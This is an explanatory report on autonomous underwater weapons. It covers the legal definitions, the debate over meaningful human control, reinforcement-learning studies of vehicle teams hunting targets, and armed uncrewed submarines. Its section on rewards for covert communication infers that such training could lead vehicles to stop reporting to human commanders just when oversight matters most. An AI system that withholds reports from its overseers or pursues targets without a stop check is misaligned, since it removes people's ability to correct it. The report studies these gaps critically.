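# Autonomous Weapons Under the Sea: Human Control, Targeting and Accountability for Learned Underwater Vehicles

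## What is the autonomous weapons debate about, and why does it reach under the sea?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets (applies force to them, for example by firing a torpedo) without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. They are debating whether people may leave the choice of a target, and the attack on it, to a machine, and within what limits. The debate developed mainly around systems in the air and on land, but it now also concerns underwater vehicles, which are uncrewed craft that operate below the surface under remote control or under their own software. Researchers are training teams of these vehicles to find, surround and follow moving targets, and navies have begun to test extra-large ones, the size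 of a small submarine, that carry torpedoes.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares definitions from the US Department of Defense, the Geneva draft of June 2026 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. All three centre on weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that, after activation, the weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, sound or some other signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, the set of readings its users want it to treat as a target. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, so a mine that explodes when a hull touches it fits the definition. A vehicle with advanced software that only steers itself does not, and neither does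 a program that recommends targets to an officer.

A navy's weapon stays within the definition even if an officer chose the kind of target beforehand. The *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft that the CCW's group of governmental experts had reached by December 2025, includes weapons for which a human operator has set the parameters of the target. A United Nations transcript of the group's closing work in 2026 records the same reading for a class of targets within which the system itself determines what to attack. "Any enemy submarine in this area" would be such a class.

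### The steps of an attack

The steps are easy to separate in anti-submarine warfare, which involves finding, following and, in war, attacking submarines. Suppose a navy at war sends three underwater vehicles to watch a stretch of deep water that enemy submarines use. The vehicles carry passive sonar, which only listens. Active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, would also reveal them.

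The vehicles detect a contact when a faint, regular hum stands out from the noise of the sea. This shows only that something is there. To classify the contact, software compares the sound with stored signatures and attaches a label, such as whale, merchant ship, or submarine of a particular class. The vehicles then track the contact by estimating its course and speed and moving to keep it within hearing. Selecting the contact means choosing it, out of everything in the area, as the thing to attack, and engaging it means firing.

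A vehicle that only tracks targets is not an autonomous weapon, however well it tracks them. The American Sea Hunter programme aimed to build such a vehicle, an uncrewed surface ship that would trail quiet diesel submarines for months. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), nevertheless discussed the worry that the ship's planned "autonomous interactions with an intelligent adversary" might one day include choosing and attacking targets. It noted that US policy allowed semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what a person has already selected. In the example of the three vehicles, the difference is whether an officer looks at the track and orders the shot.

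Selection is the hardest of these steps to define. In NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, staff pass candidate targets through successive political, legal and operational filters, and the crew about to fire must still confirm that the object they have found is the one on the list. With an autonomous weapon, people do the early filtering (this class of submarine, these waters, this week) and the machine finds a particular target that fits. Sari concludes that even a truly autonomous weapon does only part of the selection, and that a definition should therefore look at how the operator and the system divide the work. That seems right, and it matters for the submarine hunt, because a navy could say that a human selected the target, its critics could say that no human did, and both could be describing the same mission truthfully.

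### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Whether a person or a machine fires, the attack must satisfy three duties under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Distinction is the duty to attack only military objectives, such as an enemy submarine, and never civilians or civilian objects, such as a civilian research submersible. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, so a torpedo shot at a lawful target could still be unlawful if a crowded ferry were passing overhead. Precautions are the duty to do what is feasible to verify a target and limit civilian harm, including calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is the wrong one.

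A submarine captain who fires at one contact can make these judgements about that contact, at that moment. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly where and when. The ICRC infers that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make while it is active. It holds that they can do this only if they tightly limit the weapon's area and duration of operation. Sari thinks advance assessment is not enough, because the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack and nobody can fully meet it when the vehicle leaves port. If he is right, the machine, or a person who can still communicate with it, must do part of the verifying while the vehicle is at sea.

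### Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

The best-known answer to this difficulty came from Article 36, a British campaign group. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, had assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports to a supervisor, and wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal, provided the system assessed the legal principles properly. The same description fits an underwater vehicle hunting a submarine.

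Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) objected that such a loose definition of "human control" excludes almost nothing, since some person will always set some parameters of a mission. The group demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks. This required that the people responsible have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a given object as a target, and the likely effects; that a person start the attack with a positive action; and that those responsible answer for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but the group argued that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

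The phrase "meaningful human control" spread fast. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini trace an earlier use to an article of 2001/2002 but credit Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of the debate. They suggest it appealed partly because its constructive ambiguity let governments with different positions use it. But UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) pointed out that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over each attack, the weapon, or certain functions of the weapon.

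In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) feared that the term would become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and proposed a test with three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible. A fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers, passes this test, so meaningful control cannot require that someone see the target. A submarine crew that fires at a sound presumably passes too.

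### The arguments against autonomous weapons

According to the argument from control, people must understand and be able to influence each use of force, because circumstances change between activation and strike. Many critics add that, as a matter of human dignity, a decision to kill belongs to a moral agent. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish five levels of control. From highest to lowest, a human picks the target and starts the attack, chooses among options a program offers, approves the program's choice, can only overrule the program, or has no role after activation. They consider the lowest level incompatible with meaningful control, and they treat loitering, learned decision-making and swarming as reasons to insist on the higher levels. A team of trained underwater vehicles lying in wait for a submarine could combine all three. The ICRC goes further about complex swarms. It doubts that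 a commander could anticipate their effects well enough to use them lawfully, since their joint behaviour may be foreseeable only as a matter of probability.

Reliable targeting is a separate worry, because a weapon could strike the wrong target even with a human supervisor. A target profile consists of things that sensors can measure, while the lawfulness of a target may depend on things they cannot, such as an object's current use. Systems built with machine learning also make mistakes that a human operator would easily notice and avoid, as Amoroso and Tamburrini stress. The seriousness of these problems depends on the target. The ICRC contrasts a weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over with one set to detect the sonar signature and other features of a type of enemy submarine. Fleeing civilians may also be driving such trucks, whereas a merchant ship is unlikely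 to match the submarine's profile. The anti-submarine weapon is therefore less likely to hit civilians, but a signature that identifies an object only as a submarine does not show whose it is, and neutral states have submarines too.

The argument from accountability concerns who can be held responsible after an unlawful attack. Suppose a vehicle sinks a neutral submarine. The commander did not choose that target, the programmers did not send the vehicle out, and the officials who reviewed the weapon can argue that its behaviour was too complex to foresee. Criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and it may be impossible to prove that any one person had any of these. Writers on the subject call this the accountability gap. Horowitz and Scharre note that it could arise even with a weapon that complies with the law whenever it works properly, because the weapon could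 malfunction. The ICRC's legal position partly answers this argument by holding that a human always decides to launch the weapon and that humans remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. This establishes who was responsible for that judgment, but a court might still be unable to convict anyone of failing in it.

### The opposing case

Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that people also misidentify targets, and that machines may come to do so less often. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) disagree about whether machines could judge proportionality. Sparrow, a philosopher and a founding member of a group that campaigns for robot arms control, expects this to remain beyond them for the foreseeable future. Lucas, an ethicist who taught at the US Naval Academy, thinks machines may do it better than humans, whose own abilities are limited, and counts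 this among the reasons to build them. They agree that whether machines can match people is an empirical question, but better measurements would not end the dispute, because it also depends on what the rules of war are for. If the rules exist to protect civilians, a weapon that makes fewer mistakes is permissible and may even become obligatory. But if they are demands on the person who decides to kill, even an accurate weapon cannot satisfy them when no person makes that decision.

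Another defence is that existing law is enough. Alistair Burt, a British foreign office minister, took this position in March 2013 when he rejected a ban, and ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States still held it. On this view, human control is a way to comply with the law rather than a separate duty. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem a further rule would solve if a weapon can meet every existing requirement. The ICRC answers that states disagree about what the existing rules imply, and that those rules do not resolve every ethical and humanitarian question.

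In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the last session before the CCW's November review conference, the ICRC proposes a treaty that would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships. That limit would still leave room for weapons that attack military submarines, but the ICRC's other proposed conditions, on predictability, duration, area and human supervision, would be much harder for a submerged vehicle to meet.

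### Why the sea is a special case

For years, few people applied these arguments to the sea. In 2015 UNIDIR found that policy-makers were paying little attention to the maritime environment, although experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear there first. Sparrow and Lucas observed in 2016 that the ethical literature on autonomous weapons had focused almost entirely on aircraft. Attention has since widened. The UNODA record of the 2026 Geneva sessions lists a new UNIDIR field manual with scenarios in the air, on land and at sea.

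Conditions under water differ from those that shaped the debate. Radio barely penetrates water, so a commander cannot count on being able to call back a submerged vehicle. Sound travels further, but it is slow, and transmitting it reveals the vehicle's position. Few civilians are below the surface. Weapons that guide or trigger themselves, such as torpedoes and mines, have long been used there.

The difficulty of communicating under water strengthens the worry about control. A vehicle on a long patrol, for example, might not learn that the war had ended. Better equipment would only partly solve this, because a navy sends a vehicle under water largely to avoid detection, and each exchange with headquarters risks revealing it. UNIDIR saw a paradox here, since the silence that makes such vehicles useful also prevents their owners from checking on them, updating their orders or learning that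 they have gone wrong.

There are few civilians at sea, however, which should make lawful targets easier to distinguish. Sparrow and Lucas judge that if robots can learn to distinguish lawful targets anywhere, they will do so in war on and under the sea, and they consider the problem especially tractable in anti-submarine warfare. UNIDIR was more cautious about "uncluttered" waters. Most of the ocean is empty, but navies compete over busy areas such as the Red Sea and the waters around the disputed islands of the South China Sea. Traffic and seabed installations are also increasing.

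Navies have long used weapons that act on their own, which makes it harder to argue that autonomy as such is new or intolerable. For decades they have had a moored launcher that releases a torpedo when it detects the sound of an enemy submarine, and it has caused little outcry. Sparrow and Lucas warn against concluding too much from the lack of outcry, partly because the launcher stays where its owners put it, whereas an armed underwater vehicle can roam.

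## How does a team of underwater vehicles learn to pursue a target?

A roaming vehicle needs a rule for where to go next, unlike a moored launcher, which waits for a submarine to come within range. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but it then needs a lot of tuning for each set of underwater conditions, and many researchers now use machine learning instead. They call the learned rule a policy, and it maps what a vehicle senses to what it does next.

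### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a vehicle (nearly always a simulated one) makes an observation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. The action changes the situation, and the cycle repeats. Over many attempts, an algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, not just at the next step. The designers decide what earns reward but don't show the vehicle the correct manoeuvre, and training favours whatever behaviour earns the most.

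Middelkoop, Celi and colleagues, in *Optimizing Source Localization via Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Underwater Networks*, applied reinforcement learning to two simulated vehicles that listen for a source of sound. NATO's research programme on autonomous anti-submarine warfare supported the work. Each vehicle tows a line of underwater microphones that gives the direction, or bearing, of a sound but not its distance, and leaves unclear whether the sound came from the left or the right. Bearings taken from two places can locate the source. This works best when the bearings cross at a right angle and hardly works when both vehicles are in line with the source. The policy receives quantities computed from the vehicles' positions and the source's estimated position, and outputs a heading. The reward depends on how well the vehicles are positioned to locate the source, so they learn to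 move to where their bearings cross at close to a right angle.

A team is harder to train than a single vehicle because each vehicle has to adapt to others that are also learning. A turn that worked early in training, while a partner hung back, may cause a collision once the partner has learned to rush in. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the set of methods for training several learners together. The vehicles usually share a reward for good joint results, and after training each chooses its own actions.

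*Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Underwater Acoustic Tracking via Autonomous Vehicles* (Gallici, Masmitja and Martín, 2025) uses a common version of this arrangement. During training, a network called the critic receives the true position, speed and direction of every vehicle and target, and estimates how well the team is likely to do. These estimates guide changes to the policies, which receive only what a vehicle could sense or hear from its partners. The critic is removed after training, and each vehicle then acts on its own observations.

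In one set-up, the shared reward for a target is 1 when the error in its estimated position is under 10 metres. The reward falls steeply as the error grows and reaches 0 at 50 metres. If any two vehicles come too close, the whole team's reward is −1. A shared reward does not show which vehicle earned it, which complicates training and raises a question of blame if a team ever attacks the wrong thing.

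Training takes place in simulation because it requires a very large number of attempts, and each one at sea would cost money and risk losing a vehicle. The realistic simulator that Gallici and colleagues wanted to use runs too slowly with several vehicles, so they built a simplified one that is up to 30,000 times faster. They trained the policies in the simplified simulator and checked them in the realistic one, where they report tracking errors below 5 metres, even with several fast targets.

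### Three hunters and a target that listens

In *Adaptive AUV Hunting Policy with Covert Communication via Diffusion Model*, Guo, Hou and colleagues (2025) applied the same general approach to a problem closer to a submarine hunt. They describe joint underwater hunting as significant, especially for military missions. They point out that targets in earlier studies could at most observe their pursuers, while the target in their own study also eavesdrops on them.

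The simulated world is a square of water 1.2 kilometres across, at a constant depth of 200 metres, with obstacles scattered at random. Three hunters start near the middle and the target starts anywhere. At each step, each hunter receives its own speed and position and the positions of the obstacles and other vehicles, then chooses a direction and speed. Hunters can reach 0.3 metres a second and the target 0.2, both far below walking pace, but the target can accelerate twice as quickly. The target flees using an escape policy that the researchers trained beforehand.

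In Guo and colleagues' model, a hunter within 800 metres of the target obtains its location and shares it with the other hunters. From where the hunters start, that range covers almost the whole square. The hunt succeeds if all three hunters then come within 150 metres of the target and encircle it before time runs out. The paper calls these 150 metres the "attacking range", but the model contains no weapon, and nothing happens to the target once the hunters have surrounded it.

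All the hunters receive the same reward, which is the sum of three parts:

- **Encirclement.** The hunters lose points when they are unevenly spaced. Once the centre of their formation is within 120 metres of the target, they also gain points for every further reduction in that distance. Evenly spaced vehicles whose centre lies on the target have surrounded it.
- **No collisions.** Hitting another hunter or an obstacle costs 10 points.
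- **Communication the target cannot detect.** The hunters gain 10 points at each step at which their messages stay hidden and lose 10 at each step at which they do not.

In the third part, "hidden" means that the target can do barely better than chance at detecting whether the hunters are exchanging messages. The target tries to detect them by measuring the strength of the sound it receives. It can detect a message where there is none (a false alarm) or miss a real one. If it guessed blindly, the probabilities of these two errors would add up to 1. Guo and colleagues require the sum to stay at 0.96 or above. One hunter carries a jammer that covers the messages with noise. Since the power of the messages and of the jammer is constant in the model, whether a message stays hidden depends only on the distances between the hunters and the target, and the team can meet the requirement only by choosing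 where to go. The requirement doesn't hide the hunters themselves, because the target receives their positions anyway.

The team learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, because obstacles and unreliable communication make learning through live interaction very difficult under water. Its policy uses a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. The model starts from random noise and removes it in stages, leaving a plausible path for the vehicles over the next 40 time steps. A second network then works out which action would take each vehicle to the next point on that path.

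Guo and colleagues compared their method with three others that also learn from recorded data, MACQL, OMAR and MADIFF. They report that it learned faster and succeeded significantly more often, but they show the success rates only as curves, without giving numbers. They also measured how detectable the messages were over 50 runs, and the average stayed within the limit at every step. Individual runs could still have exceeded the limit, and a single lapse might expose a team that relies on hiding.

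### From the simulator to the water

That study did not test vehicles in water, and neither did most of the newer work. In *Multi-AUV Ad-hoc network-based Target Tracking*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of four to ten vehicles following two or three targets, using a method called VGG-MADiffRL that also builds on a diffusion model. They started the vehicles 4.5 kilometres from the target and judged the tracking against an error threshold of 0.8 kilometres.

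| Team | Accuracy of VGG-MADiffRL | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 4 vehicles, 2 targets | 74.6% | 65.0% |
| 6 vehicles, 2 targets | 72.7% | 63.0% |
| 8 vehicles, 3 targets | 77.4% | 67.8% |
| 10 vehicles, 3 targets | 61.5% | 49.4% |

A lead of about ten points in every setting is a solid result for the algorithm. The percentages are a fair way to rank algorithms against each other, but they are not a reliable forecast of performance at sea. The targets moved at a constant velocity and did not try to escape. The vehicles located them with active sonar, which would have immediately revealed the team to a target like the one in Guo and colleagues' study. The published settings are also hard to match with any real ocean. Taken literally, 400 steps of 0.1 seconds make a run of 40 seconds, in which a vehicle would have to travel at over 90 metres a second to get from 4.5 kilometres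 to within 0.8.

Assumptions about communication vary just as widely. In *Multi-AUV Ad-hoc Networks-Based Multi-Target Tracking Based on Scene-Adaptive Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a simulation study, twelve vehicles kept an accuracy of 84% despite noise. The study limits messages to a range of 300 metres and a rate of 9.6 kilobits a second to represent poor underwater links. Middelkoop and colleagues report that the modems on their own vehicles carry at best one 60-byte message a second, a twentieth of the simulated rate, and lose many of those messages. Modems differ, but a team that coordinates well at the higher rate may not do so at the lower one.

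In *M2GRPO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built robot sharks 68 centimetres long that swim by beating their tails, and ran them in water. They trained two of the robots in simulation to catch a faster third (0.3 metres a second against 0.2). A capture requires only that one pursuer get within a set distance of the evader, not that the pursuers surround it. In simulation the policy succeeded in 97% and 93% of trials in two settings, one with an evader that had learned to escape and one with an evader that moved at random, and it beat three standard methods in both. In a separate comparison, the full policy caught the evader 92% of the time, against 86% without a record of past observations and 81% without the part that models how the robots relate to one another.

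The researchers then tested three robotic sharks in an indoor pool measuring 4 metres by 4. In the one run they describe in detail, two pursuers chased the evader into a corner and nearly caught it after 14.5 seconds, but it escaped. From about 26 seconds, one pursuer moved to cut off its path while the other closed in, and they caught it in a corner. This shows that the policy can steer physical robots in water, which most work in the field has not shown. But Feng and colleagues give no success rate for the pool tests, the robots received information by radio rather than by sound, and sensing the evader with onboard equipment is left to future work.

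The same reservation applies to *Cooperative Bearing-Only Target Pursuit via Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Li, Wang and colleagues trained a team of robots to follow a target using only its direction, which is also what passive sonar provides. In their experiment, on dry land, three small wheeled robots followed a fourth that a person drove by hand. Within a 30-second run, the error in their following distance fell from about 1.5 metres to under 0.3, and the estimate of the target's position stayed within 2 centimetres. The researchers took the directions from a motion-capture system in the room rather than from cameras on the robots, added noise to them, and ran the estimation and control on one computer. They argue, reasonably, that this tests the control method, which does not depend on how the robots detect the target, but detection is a large part of the difficulty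 under water.

In 2023, Ivan Masmitjà and colleagues tested a learned tracker at sea on a single surface vehicle, which followed a moving underwater target by measuring the distance to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Underwater Target Tracking* describes more than 15 hours of these trials. *Reinforcement learning helps underwater robots to locate and track objects*, an account from UPC, the Catalan university involved, left teams of vehicles to future research. Masmitjà also co-wrote the work with Gallici, which trains teams and tests them in a simulator.

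None of these team studies reports a trial in the open sea. *Task-Semantic Graph-Driven Distributed Agent Networking for Underwater Target Tracking* (2026) leaves tests in real water to later work. The NATO-supported study went as far as testing its policy in a second, more realistic simulator. The policy had trained with perfect knowledge of where the sound came from, but in the second simulator it had to rely on a position estimated from imperfect directions. It did about as well as traditional methods and coped with the loss of up to 60% of messages. Middelkoop and colleagues warn, however, that the policy may have transferred so well because of simplifying assumptions in the experiment. Similar caution seems right for all of these studies, which make it plausible but don't yet show that a trained team could follow a real submarine.

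### What the rewards leave out

A policy's training also limits what anyone can expect of it when something unforeseen happens. For a weapon, the most important things missing from the training are uncertainty about what the target is, a penalty for pursuing the wrong thing, and a human order to stop.

| Study | How the vehicles know the target | What the reward covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | They obtain its location within 800 metres | Encirclement, collisions, hidden messages |
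| Feng and colleagues | Each observation includes information on the evader | Capture, distance to the evader, staying inside the area |
| Ma and colleagues | Each observation includes the targets' relative positions | Distance to the target, collisions, distance to landmarks |
| Li and colleagues | They receive directions to the one target vehicle | Searching, keeping the target in view and in range, a good viewing geometry, collisions |
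| Gallici and colleagues | They pick up range signals from the targets | Tracking error or distance to the targets, collisions |

In all of these studies the designers settle the target's identity in advance, so the robots never have to work out whether they are following the right object. Li and colleagues use "unknown target" to mean one whose position and velocity are unknown. The simulated waters contain obstacles and other members of the team, but no fishing boat, whale or neutral submarine that a vehicle could mistake for its target, so training never penalizes a vehicle for pursuing the wrong object. *Diffusion-Guided Cooperative Policy Learning for Target Tracking* (2026) has the same gap, because its reward covers only pursuing the target and avoiding obstacles and other vehicles.

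Suppose a navy combined such a policy with software that classifies sounds, and the software labelled a neutral submarine as hostile. The vehicles would close in on it as skilfully as on an enemy, since nothing in their training would stop them, and the pursuit would count as a success by the studies' own measures. A high capture rate is therefore no evidence of reliable targeting, because it measures how well the vehicles pursue the target they are given, not how often the sonar software misidentifies targets.

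Designers could add a penalty for pursuing the wrong target, but a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can offset a penalty. In Guo and colleagues' published weights, a collision subtracts 10 points, whereas inside 120 metres the encirclement reward rises by 6,000 for each unit of distance the formation moves closer to the target. If that unit is a metre, as the other settings suggest, a small gain in position outweighs hundreds of collisions. Under the duty of distinction, however, no amount of military success makes up for deliberately attacking a civilian vessel. A penalty could make wrong pursuits rarer, but a rule that must hold every time would need to be enforced outside the reward, for instance by a check that the policy cannot override.

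These studies also include no human order to call off the pursuit. In their models, a run ends when the vehicles succeed or time runs out. Some do include people at the start. In *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the lead vehicle comes up near the surface to receive its task from a station on shore, including the location and size of the search area. It then dives and directs the others. Ma and colleagues go further and describe a surface vessel that receives commands by satellite, passes them down to the team and collects progress reports. This link could carry an order to stop, but they neither model such an order nor test how the team would respond.

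Ma and colleagues also describe a system that keeps updating its policies from what the vehicles experience. If a weapon did this, its policy at the end of a patrol could differ from the one tested beforehand.

These gaps are understandable, because the researchers wanted to know whether vehicles can cooperate in a pursuit, and engineers normally study that separately from identification and command. Gallici and colleagues have marine science in mind, where the target may be a tagged animal and following it harms nobody. A navy could build a stop command in separate, conventional software that overrides the learned policy. But these experiments don't show how the rest of a team would behave if the command reached only one vehicle.

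### A reward for silence

The penalty for detectable communication raises another problem, which none of the studies examines. The following account of it is an inference from how their rewards work.

A person who supervises a pursuit needs reports from the vehicles, but the target might detect any report they send. In Guo and colleagues' model, the only messages are those between hunters, which help the team surround its target. If a designer added reports to a human commander, a report could lower the team's reward if the target detected it, and it couldn't raise the reward, because no part of the reward depends on whether anyone is supervising. Training would then push the vehicles to send fewer reports, or to send them from positions where they are harder to hear, even if the vehicles had no tendency to avoid oversight.

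A simulation in *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the inference some support, because its vehicles chose when to transmit. Four vehicles pursued one target while a separate eavesdropper listened. The vehicles relied on passive sonar, so they needed to share what they heard to locate the target well. Vehicles that never communicated did worst. Vehicles that transmitted at every step did better, but their messages could interfere with one another. The learned policy did best among the practical schemes, scoring about 20% higher than an earlier method on capture rate divided by the number of steps taken.

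It achieved this by communicating selectively. The vehicles transmitted more while the target's position was uncertain and less once they had located it well. This makes sense for the team, since another message adds little by then. But a supervising officer has little to judge until the team has a good fix. Once it has one and the vehicles are closing in, the officer would want to hear what they have found and decide whether the pursuit should continue. Under a policy like this, the vehicles would transmit less at about that point.

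It is hard to say how strong this effect would be. Designers could reward reports to a commander, or require one before the vehicles come within a certain distance of the target, and accept a higher risk of detection. The penalty applies only to sending messages. A vehicle does not reveal itself by listening, so a team trained to keep quiet could still obey a command to stop if it received one. But the commander would have to decide whether to send that command without having heard from the team.

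## Which of these vehicles count as autonomous weapons?

The trained teams in those studies carried no weapons, but navies have begun to arm underwater vehicles. Whether a real vehicle counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether it can fire a weapon and who chooses its targets. Navies readily announce that a vehicle is armed but seldom explain who chooses its targets.

### Systems that listen and follow

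The learned software that navies are publicly known to have tried against submarines mostly analyses sound, and does not steer a vehicle or fire a weapon. In May 2025, the German defence company Helsing announced the SG-1 Fathom, an unarmed glider that sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy and uses its wings to turn that motion into forward travel. Gliders are too slow to chase submarines, but Helsing says the Fathom can patrol for up to three months and that its software, a model trained on recorded sound, can tell apart individual vessels of the same class.

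In July 2026 the US Navy tested SensorMAX, a Lockheed Martin program, during RIMPAC, a multinational exercise in the Pacific. As Peck reported in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (2026), helicopters dropped sonobuoys (floating listening devices), and the program analysed the sound and helped the crews identify targets. When a new sound turned up, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and sent the update to the helicopter over an encrypted link. Lockheed estimates each retraining takes under five minutes, and says a crew can now follow eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before.

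Both figures measure speed and workload, not how often the program mislabels a contact. Quick updates could also spread wrong labels through the fleet quickly. The trial involved no underwater vehicle, but Lockheed presents the software as suitable for any acoustic sensor, so a navy might well install something like it on an underwater vehicle.

Sea Hunter, the American ship meant to trail submarines, began as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its navigation and collision-avoidance systems passed trials on a test boat in January 2015, according to Sparrow and Lucas, and trials of the ship itself were due to begin in 2016. DARPA handed the ship to the navy's research office in 2018, and the navy has since used it for wider experiments with uncrewed ships. No public record shows a learned pursuit policy on board. Sea Hunter also stays on the surface, where a person can stay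 in contact with it far more easily than with a submerged vehicle.

### The Excalibur firing

On 13 September 2026, at a test range on the west coast of Scotland, the Royal Navy's XV Excalibur fired a torpedo. Excalibur is an extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicle (XLUUV) that MSubs built in Plymouth. It is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) reports that neither Britain nor the United States had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before. The two countries ran the trial under AUKUS, their security partnership with Australia.

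The weapon was an exercise version of the Mk 48, the US Navy's heavyweight torpedo for attacking surface ships and submarines. The work concentrated on the interfaces between torpedo and vehicle, as Allison explains in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (2026). The engineers wanted to show that the American torpedo would work with the British vehicle mechanically, electrically and in software. They were not testing whether Excalibur could find a target or tell a hostile submarine from a neutral one.

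Naval Today doesn't report who ordered the shot. The American admiral whom both Naval Today and Allison quote discusses interchangeability and combat power but not who commanded the weapon. Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* mentions a "specialist management system to fire and control" the torpedo. Such a system could carry out an order from a person on shore, follow a schedule loaded before the vehicle left, or act on its own software's decision. A person very probably gave the order, because safety staff on a test range have to know when a torpedo will run, but this is an inference. Sources differ even on the torpedo's model, which Shephard identifies as a Mod 4, while Rafidiarimanda, in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (2026), passes on a report that it was a Mod 7.

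A remote order would have been conceivable. The Royal Navy (2025) announced that it had communicated with Excalibur from Australia while the vehicle was submerged on the other side of the world. In the headline, the uncrewed submarine was "controlled from across the world", but the test was of the ability to communicate, which may mean much less than steering the vehicle or authorising an attack. Who decides is now a more pressing question because the next phase, Project CUTLASS, will use a different vehicle, Anduril's Dive-XL, to work on command and control and on tactics.

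There is no public evidence that learned software played any part in the firing. The trial still matters to the debate because it removed a practical obstacle. Once an uncrewed vehicle can safely launch a torpedo on command, it needs only a software change to issue that command itself.

### Other armed or potentially armed vehicles

Boeing originally planned to deliver the first of the US Navy's five Orca XLUUVs by December 2020 and all five by the end of 2022. In September 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found the effort at least three years late and at least $242 million, or 64%, over its original cost estimate. Boeing delivered a first test vehicle in December 2023.

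The navy has planned to use the Orca to lay Hammerhead, a mine that would sit tethered to the seabed and release a torpedo at a passing submarine. The Orca would only deliver the mine, which would select the target itself, perhaps weeks after the vehicle had left.

China showed large uncrewed underwater vehicles at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, but a parade doesn't show what their software does. In July 2021, the *South China Morning Post* reported on a paper by researchers at Harbin Engineering University about a 2010 trial in which an underwater vehicle detected a dummy submarine with its sonar, classified it and hit it with an unarmed torpedo, all without human guidance. If that account is accurate, engineers demonstrated a vehicle that fires on its own 16 years before Excalibur's trial. However, the account rests on one newspaper's reading of one paper, and a dummy target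 that the researchers had placed themselves is a much easier test than a patrol.

Russia's best-known uncrewed underwater weapon is Poseidon, a very large nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it with its reactor running. Its presumed targets are coastal cities and bases, whose positions planners know in advance. Poseidon may travel a very long way without human contact, but it would not have to choose a target when it arrived, so it does not count as an autonomous weapon.

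Ukraine has attacked the Russian fleet in the Black Sea with uncrewed underwater vehicles called "Sub Sea Baby", according to Rafidiarimanda. Ukraine's security service said in December 2025 that one had struck a submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, and Russia denied any damage. A person can pick out a submarine at its berth from a photograph, so in an attack like this the vehicle does not have to choose the target.

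| System | What it does | Learned software publicly known? |
|---|---|---|
| SG-1 Fathom | Listens from an unarmed glider | Yes, to classify sounds |
| SensorMAX | Analyses sonobuoy data for aircrews | Yes, to classify sounds |
| Sea Hunter | Surface ship intended to trail submarines | No |
| XV Excalibur | Has fired an exercise torpedo | No |
| Orca | Intended to lay mines, among other tasks | No |
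| Chinese XLUUVs | Roles uncertain | No |
| Poseidon | Carries a nuclear warhead to a distant target | No |
| Sub Sea Baby | Attacks ships and submarines | No |

So far, navies and companies have publicised vehicles that carry weapons and, separately, learned software that classifies sounds. The "No" entries are weak evidence, though, because a navy with a learned attack policy would have good reason to keep it secret.

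### Three definitions and what divides them

The December 2025 version of the CCW group's rolling text describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify a target, select it and engage it with no human operator stepping in. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers any system that, after someone has activated it, can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The ICRC's definition is close to the Pentagon's but adds that a match between sensor readings and a target profile triggers the strike.

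These definitions give the same answer for most weapons. They differ in borderline cases, partly because the Geneva text also requires the weapon to "identify" its target. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) had commented on an earlier draft that covered systems able to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. Under that wording, a weapon needed only to identify or select a target, not both, before engaging it. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, records that the chair later put "identify" back next to "select and engage" and replaced "user" with "operator".

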